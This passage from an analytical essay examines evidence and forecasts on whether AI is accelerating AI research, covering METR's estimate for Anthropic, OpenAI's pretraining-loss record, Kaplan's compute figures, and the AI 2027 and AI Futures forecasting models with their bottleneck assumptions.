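The last column attributes METR's remaining 20% to other causes. According to Barlark, Tadepalli concedes that costs probably rise, but replies that AI's share reaches 80% only if they rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. This matches the table if the 80% is a share of the joint gain. AI's share of the whole acceleration stays below one-half only if the cost of extra compute rises no more than about 1.2-fold with each doubling, so the headline result is fragile.

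Another objection is that Anthropic may not have been able to reallocate its chips so quickly. For labor to account for 80% of the joint gain, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because dividing up chips is among the decisions that laboratories care about most. That argument addresses slow management better than limited supply, since a company that wants twice as many chips may have to wait for someone to build a data center.

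The main weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this against its accounts, and even Epoch AI, which estimates spending on R&D compute at several companies, can't separate Anthropic's staffing costs from its other expenses. METR did see internal compute figures, but the public text is compatible with two readings of how it treated them. METR may already have counted unusual growth in experiment compute among the causes other than AI, in which case Tadepalli subtracts it a second time, or it may have credited AI with everything that AI led the company to buy.

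### Whether bought compute loosens the bottleneck

Whether those chips' contribution counts as part of AI's effect depends on the comparison. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the chips, so their contribution counts and METR's 80% can stand. If Anthropic had kept its AI but could not get the chips, it would have lost their contribution, so the lower figure is the right one. The first comparison might matter to a company planning its budget, but the second is needed to understand what AI can do when chips are scarce.

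In the case Tadepalli describes, the company runs twice as many experiments because it has twice as many chips, and each experiment still takes as much compute as before. Its compute bottleneck is less severe only because it reallocated or bought chips. Better models have not changed how much research a chip can support, and the relief ends when there are no more chips to reallocate or buy. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result favors rules that restrict R&D compute, which would slow progress by more than one would expect from METR's 80%.

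Better models can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. But while chip factories are at full capacity, some of the additional chips one laboratory buys would otherwise have gone to its competitors.

Spending on chips can't settle the question in the other direction either. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for each experiment, a laboratory might well buy more chips, because each would be more useful. METR's finding that experiment compute is not about to stop progress would be true whether each chip now supported more useful experiments or Anthropic simply expected to keep buying chips.

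### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures concern an earlier stage, pretraining. In a November 22 post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss at this stage for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the token that comes next. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the company kept out of training.

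| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Microsoft measured its own model on the same text with the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and found it close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

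Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, about the same as that of the later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3 in 2026. METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The rounded values give a similar ratio of about six, since loss fell by roughly 0.08 in the three years after ChatGPT's release and by roughly 0.15 in the first eleven months of 2026.

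This is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. A common scaling law has the form

loss = floor + constant / compute^α

where the floor is the part of the text that no model could predict. If compute grows by the same multiple every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same proportion every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. A steeper fall needs faster growth in compute, better algorithms or better data.

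It doesn't follow that OpenAI's research is going seven times faster, because the amount of compute a given fall is equivalent to depends on the floor, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is. With an illustrative α of 0.15, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 21 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 300 times as much if it is 0.65.

The comparison also understates progress from 2022 through 2025, because chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, improves a model enormously without reducing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's models made great progress during the plateau, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of it to post-training and the move to reasoning. A company that shifted its attention from post-training back to pretraining could produce a curve like this one without making faster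 progress overall.

Measurement problems may also have exaggerated the contrast. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the published values may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer packs 5% more text into each token, an equally good model has a loss about 5% higher, which would hide some of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4. With that correction, the rounded values show loss falling about four times as fast in 2026, rather than six times. The 2026 fall would remain, as long as the recent models share a tokenizer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the whole curve could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

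OpenAI's account of the cause differs from what METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. On that account, the steep curve is not a direct measurement of AI speeding up its own development. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different companies and differ in scope. OpenAI was explaining one stage of training over most of a year, while METR's 80% applies to all of Anthropic's acceleration as of October.

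Pachocki expects the larger effect to come later. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the results changed suddenly when it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks deep learning could see a similar burst of results as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple insights for years. That would be a clear example of a larger gain per model loosening a bottleneck, in this case the supply of good ideas. However, mathematics is an easier case because proofs can be checked without experiments, and Pachocki concedes that deep learning depends on them more.

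### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's own figures on OpenAI's measure. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

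The post discloses for the first time that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available, and that outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. This supports the part of METR's argument that Tadepalli does not dispute, which is that bigger training runs did not cause the acceleration.

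Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if chips matter mainly as a means of finding better algorithms, which is how they enter Greenblatt's formula. Kaplan's account would raise the share of progress that the formula assigns to algorithms. With Greenblatt's share of two-thirds, an overall pace of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve 2.35 times as fast, and labor alone would need an acceleration of 4.7 to achieve that. If the share is nine-tenths, algorithms have to improve only twice as fast, and labor needs an acceleration of 3.5. A larger share for algorithms therefore means that a smaller acceleration of labor can explain the same measured pace.

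Epoch AI suggests that most of what is called "algorithmic progress" may come from better training data. AI can write, filter and grade huge amounts of data. This work uses chips, but it may need fewer large experiments than designing a new architecture.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

The largest single step in the public record is Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a rise of 13.6 points a year on its index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out shortly afterward, was one point above the line, within the usual scatter.

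Anthropic stated that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research. This is evidence against AI feedback as the main cause of the jump, and so is the timing, because much of the research must have happened in 2025 with weaker models. But the statement covers only gains that Anthropic could trace to a source. If AI wrote the code for a hundred experiments and a person noticed the one that mattered, the idea would count as human even though the person might have needed months longer without AI.

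Todd considers other explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up in areas where it had been behind. Mythos Preview could also be a larger model, since it began a new and more expensive tier. Kaplan's figure doesn't exclude this, because it applies to most of the company's 2026 models and Mythos Preview may be an exception. If size was the reason, the next models should have fallen back toward the old trend line, as Opus 4.7 did.

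METR's estimate suggests that the internal models did not fall back. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have finished the year to October about 12 points above the old line. Mythos Preview had already supplied nearly 6 of those points by April, so the company gained about as much again in the following six months, when its researchers could use Mythos Preview and its successors. The calculation is rough because METR's baseline period differs slightly from Anthropic's and a fitted slope doesn't show the last model's actual score. Even so, it explains how human research could account for much of the year's acceleration while AI accounts for most of it now. The pattern is also what one would expect if a large gain in one model helped produce the next, although extra compute for experiments would have the same effect.

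### Larger steps or more frequent models

All of these figures measure progress over time. The argument about bottlenecks is about gains per model, and the two are related by simple multiplication:

pace = gain per model × models per year

A pace of 1.9 could mean that each model improves on the last by 1.9 times as much, or that improvements of the same size come 1.9 times as often.

Anthropic has been finishing models more often. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, completed training in July, August–September and September–October, or roughly one every six weeks. At 1.9 times the old pace, the index rises by about 26 points a year, or 3 points in six weeks. If the eight models on the old trend line arrived between March 2024 and February 2026, they came a little over three months apart, and each gained between 3 and 4 points on the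 one before. On these numbers, the gain per model is no larger than it was, and the whole acceleration comes from finishing models more often.

The comparison may be unfair to the recent models. The older list consists mainly of models that Anthropic released, and it omits others the company must have trained in those years. Counting them would make the old steps smaller and more frequent. Models 2, 3 and 4 also may not each have begun with a new pretraining run. If several share a base and differ only in later training, they are parts of one iteration.

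OpenAI's loss record shows the same pattern. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In 2026 it fell by 0.15 over at least four models (GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the one that reached 0.76), an average of less than 0.04 each. A reduction of 0.04 near the floor may matter more than one of 0.08 far above it, so these figures don't prove that the steps have become less important. They do rule out the simplest account, in which models arrive on the old schedule and each brings a much bigger improvement.

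More frequent models can still loosen bottlenecks. A laboratory that gets a somewhat better research assistant every six weeks may do as well as one that gets a much better assistant every three months, and it can use the improvements sooner. How models became more frequent matters more. Anthropic may have shortened its training runs, which would mean it used efficiency gains to relax a constraint that faster coding could not. Or it may have run several at once. Overlapping runs need more chips and do not relax any constraint. They also weaken the feedback between successive models, because Model 2 can hardly have helped design Model 3 if Model 3 was already in training when Model 2 was finished.

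To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know when each run started and ended, which base model it used, how many chips it took and how many experiments came before it. METR had access to some of this information for Anthropic. The public versions give the end dates of three runs, which show that models have been arriving faster but aren't enough to work out why.

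## Forecasting models: what they assume about later bottlenecks

Outsiders can't yet tell why Anthropic's models have been arriving faster, but anyone forecasting the next few years has to assume an explanation. Early forecasts depended much less on that assumption. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated that companies would have enough compute to train an AI as capable as a person in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that when Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Both dates now look too late, mostly because compute and algorithms improved faster than the forecasters expected.

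### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The forecasters first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI or extra compute. They then divided by the speedup they expected from AI:

| Milestone reached | Assumed speedup | Time people would need to reach the next milestone | Most work that could stay at human speed |
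|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 3.4 years | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence | 2,000x | – | 0.05% |

People would need about 117 years for the three steps. The steps would take 22 months if each speedup stayed at its starting value until the next milestone, or about ten months if the speedup rose steadily between milestones.

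The last column of the table is calculated from Amdahl's law and assumes that AI does everything else instantly. The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises the main objection to the forecast. It points out that AI research includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and that some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. Amdahl's law often becomes a problem at speedups as small as 2x, and a 2,000x speedup would be possible only if almost none of the work stayed slow.

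The forecasters had anticipated this objection. They imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out took half of researchers' time, much better choices could more than double the pace of progress. The slow step would take as long as before but yield more, which is the argument for larger gains per iteration. The critic replied that research has many more than two parts, and that progress is not simply the product of progress in each. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire long after it learned to carry them out.

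Ryan Greenblatt answered that the critic had misunderstood the milestones. A superhuman coder has to beat the best engineers at every engineering task, including the hardest to automate. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the same for all of AI research, which Greenblatt took to mean beating people at basically everything except vision. An AI that left people with a slow task would not have reached the milestone. Greenblatt also complained that the critic had said little about compute. He argued that, without a shortage of compute, the same objections would apply to pure mathematics, but that a billion fast copies of each of the best mathematicians would surely speed up progress there more than a thousandfold.

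The critic accepted the correction and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But the critic thought the early milestones might take longer, because an AI that has to be good at everything is harder to build, and people would have to build the first one without its help. The critic still doubted that AI would improve quickly at messy tasks without clear scores, or that such large speedups were possible with a nearly fixed supply of chips, real-world data and human experts.

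The second doubt is more serious, because defining a milestone to exclude slow human tasks doesn't add chips. To reach 25x on the same hardware, AI would have to learn far more from each experiment. One participant in the discussion thought better judgment and flawless execution could make a given amount of compute over 100 times more useful. The participant extrapolated that figure from a guess that the best employees of AI companies use compute ten times as well as the median employee.

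### A model that includes experiment compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this method in December. With median parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for about one year of the delay. Two more years came from assuming that AI affects research less before that milestone, partly because the old method had wrongly assumed that ideas don't get harder to find. The rest came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and from new estimates of how fast coding skills improve.

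The new model measures an AI's capability by its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks and gets more efficient at those it can already do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about a third, so the ones that still need people limit how much coding gets done overall. Adding coders also helps less than speeding them up. By default, quadrupling the number of coders working in parallel is worth as much as doubling their speed.

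The model then combines coding labor and experiment compute in a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Since this is below 1, even unlimited coding labor can speed up research only up to a limit. The forecasters' 90% range for that limit is wide, from 2x to 201x.

Research judgment enters separately. The model gives the median researcher at a company a value of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand researcher a value of about 3.7. AI's judgment improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest. Judgment multiplies the value of every experiment:

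growth rate of software efficiency = constant × judgment × experiments / efficiency^β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which improves both coding and judgment in the next round.

In the model, experiment compute grows only when the company gets more chips. In the earlier terms, the model treats γ and φ as equal, so better software never changes how many useful experiments a chip can run. This keeps the compute bottleneck fixed, but the model also multiplies by judgment, which lets the company get around it. A skeptical reader objected that researchers learn judgment from experiments, and that this judgment goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, a shortage of experiments would eventually slow the growth of judgment too, and the model would overstate how far judgment can make up for a lack of chips.

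Suppose AI does all the research, and coding and the supply of chips stop improving. If judgment grows as efficiency^m, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency^(m−β), so progress speeds up only if m exceeds β. The forecasters call this speedup a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameters, it happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, which by this formula means that judgment improved at about four-fifths of the rate needed to keep the doubling time constant.

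Other estimates of the gap are much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the whole self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam wrote before METR's findings on Anthropic came out, and the loop in that estimate may differ slightly from the one in the AI Futures Project's model. Still, a modest change in one parameter would close a shortfall of a fifth, while closing one of 80% or more would take a different kind of AI or much more compute.

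### What moves the dates

In the original version of the new model, the date when AI can do all of a company's coding depended mainly on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, expected the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Assuming exponential growth instead, with everything else unchanged, would have delayed the forecast date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034.

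The required horizon is also a judgment call. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one.

After coding is automated, the speed of progress depends most on how fast AI's judgment improves. The forecasters first estimated this from how quickly AI had moved through the human range at other skills. In August 2026 Lifland raised the estimated rate by about a tenth because of early results from P-Zero Research, which had tested research judgment directly and found Claude Opus 5 about level with human experts. But its tasks had answers that could be checked, so the finding may not apply to choosing large experiments with uncertain outcomes. Kokotajlo kept his rate, which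 was already 30% higher than Lifland's new one. Two other parameters can also stretch the period between automated coding and superintelligence to more than six and a half years: the ceiling on what coding can add, and how much research would slow down if a company had only a tenth of its experiment compute.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival model with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no separate term for judgment. Its median date for automating over 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Bottlenecks loosen in this model because companies keep adding chips at the present rate and AI takes over more tasks. The model predicts rapid progress without a leap in judgment, though such a leap could make it come sooner. If the supply of chips grew more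 slowly, the date would be later.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead switched to extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when AI can do all coding. Reaching that point takes about 4.2 doublings, which gives a date of May 2028. With the doubling time of 3.5 months suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

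The August update also had the model simulate the training runs needed to put better algorithms to use, which made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, took the earlier omission as a warning of possible other sequential steps that nobody had thought of. Halstead gave a 25% chance that such steps would put at least six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. Lifland moved the date for automated coding later, partly because the model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms.

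### The November revision

METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9 and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model did not predict this speedup. The August version put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets.

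All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They arrived at these forecasts by comparing several methods:

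| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Exponential growth continues |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate |
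| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Each point adds more speed than the last |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Software progress can sustain itself without more hardware |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 | Better coding and judgment keep feeding back into research |

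Most of the methods use recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their data were independent. If METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, several of the dates would shift together. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration, which lowers the speedup from AI in the same calculation from 1.7x to 1.4x.

The earliest date has another weakness. The forecasters got it by keeping only the few simulations in which AI had already sped up research a lot. Research in those simulations also accelerates quickly later, because the parameters that speed it up before full automation tend to speed it up afterward. But the model may underpredict the present speedup because its equations are wrong, and selecting its fastest runs doesn't correct them. The forecasters looked for the source of the error and reached no firm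 conclusion. When they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later, because research in the simulations that matched only the November figure had typically accelerated faster than the two figures together imply.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to evidence they should have taken into account months ago. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

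### Cotra's extrapolation

On November 6 Cotra reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler calculation. To double overall progress through software alone, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If algorithmic progress is a Cobb-Douglas function of labor and experiment compute, weighted equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required labor speedup to about ten times. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. If each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

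"Naive" is Cotra's own word. Cotra also calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and had not seen METR's unredacted report.

Compounding also requires AI's contribution to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Cotra notes that the uplift AI gives to labor has to keep rising to maintain a faster pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. Suppose that staff double and experiment compute triples every year, that the two matter equally, and that this has been just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If AI doubles that rate, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, and the uplift has to grow sixfold a year to keep progress from slowing. The productivity that Anthropic's staff reported rose almost fivefold between early 2026 and October, a yearly rate of more than sixfold, which would be enough if staff exaggerated by the same factor throughout.

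The supply of chips is a harder condition to meet. A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling, so the calculation assumes that labor can always make up for compute. The match with staff reports is no evidence for this, because a function with a ceiling can fit them just as well. With a σ of 0.7, equal weights and Greenblatt's two-thirds share for algorithms, doubling overall progress takes a labor speedup of about 12, even before ideas get harder, which also matches the reports. But unlimited labor could then raise overall progress to only 3.7 times its old pace on the same chips. Today's figures are therefore consistent both with an acceleration that compounds and with one that soon levels off. To get past that ceiling, later models would have to make experiments need less compute or choose them better, or the company would have to buy more chips.

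The gains also have to include the research skills that models still lack. If models keep improving at well-specified tasks but not at judging uncertain experiments, the index that METR used could still rise quickly while each new model helps research less than the one before.

### Earlier forecasts of the 2026 speedup

*AI 2027* forecasts that AI will master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, some time in 2026, and that it will then speed up research by between 1.05x and 1.6x. METR's figures imply a speedup just above that range, although their large margin of error covers much of that range.

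Estimates made during 2026 were mostly lower. The August update cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had made research labor 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, labor would have to be about 3.7 times as productive. Either the labor gain roughly doubled within months, or the earlier estimate was too low.

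The project's assessment of its own predictions changed just as sharply. In August the forecasters judged that the world was moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, with research uplift further behind than most other measures. In November they calculated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Research probably didn't accelerate that much in three months, so new evidence must explain much of the change. Uplift is the main quantity in these models, and the forecasters had little direct data on it until METR's investigation.

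The old method ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the compute needed for experiments. The new method corrected both in December 2025, but over the next eleven months the forecasters responded to events by moving their dates most of the way back to the old forecast. These revisions don't show that they were wrong to add bottlenecks. The old forecast may have come close because its errors offset one another, for example if it left out real constraints but also underestimated how useful AI would be before it could work alone.

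Data on task length point in the other direction. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Companies may be delegating harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, but Naam's data are closer to ordinary research than a benchmark is.

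A large speedup and slow growth in task length can both be real. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of their acceleration came from AI assisting people, which doesn't require agents that can work alone for weeks. If both are real, the forecasts were too low for assisted research and too high for autonomous research. Speedups of 25x and above depend on autonomous research, because people who had to supervise every few hours of work would become the bottleneck well below that level.
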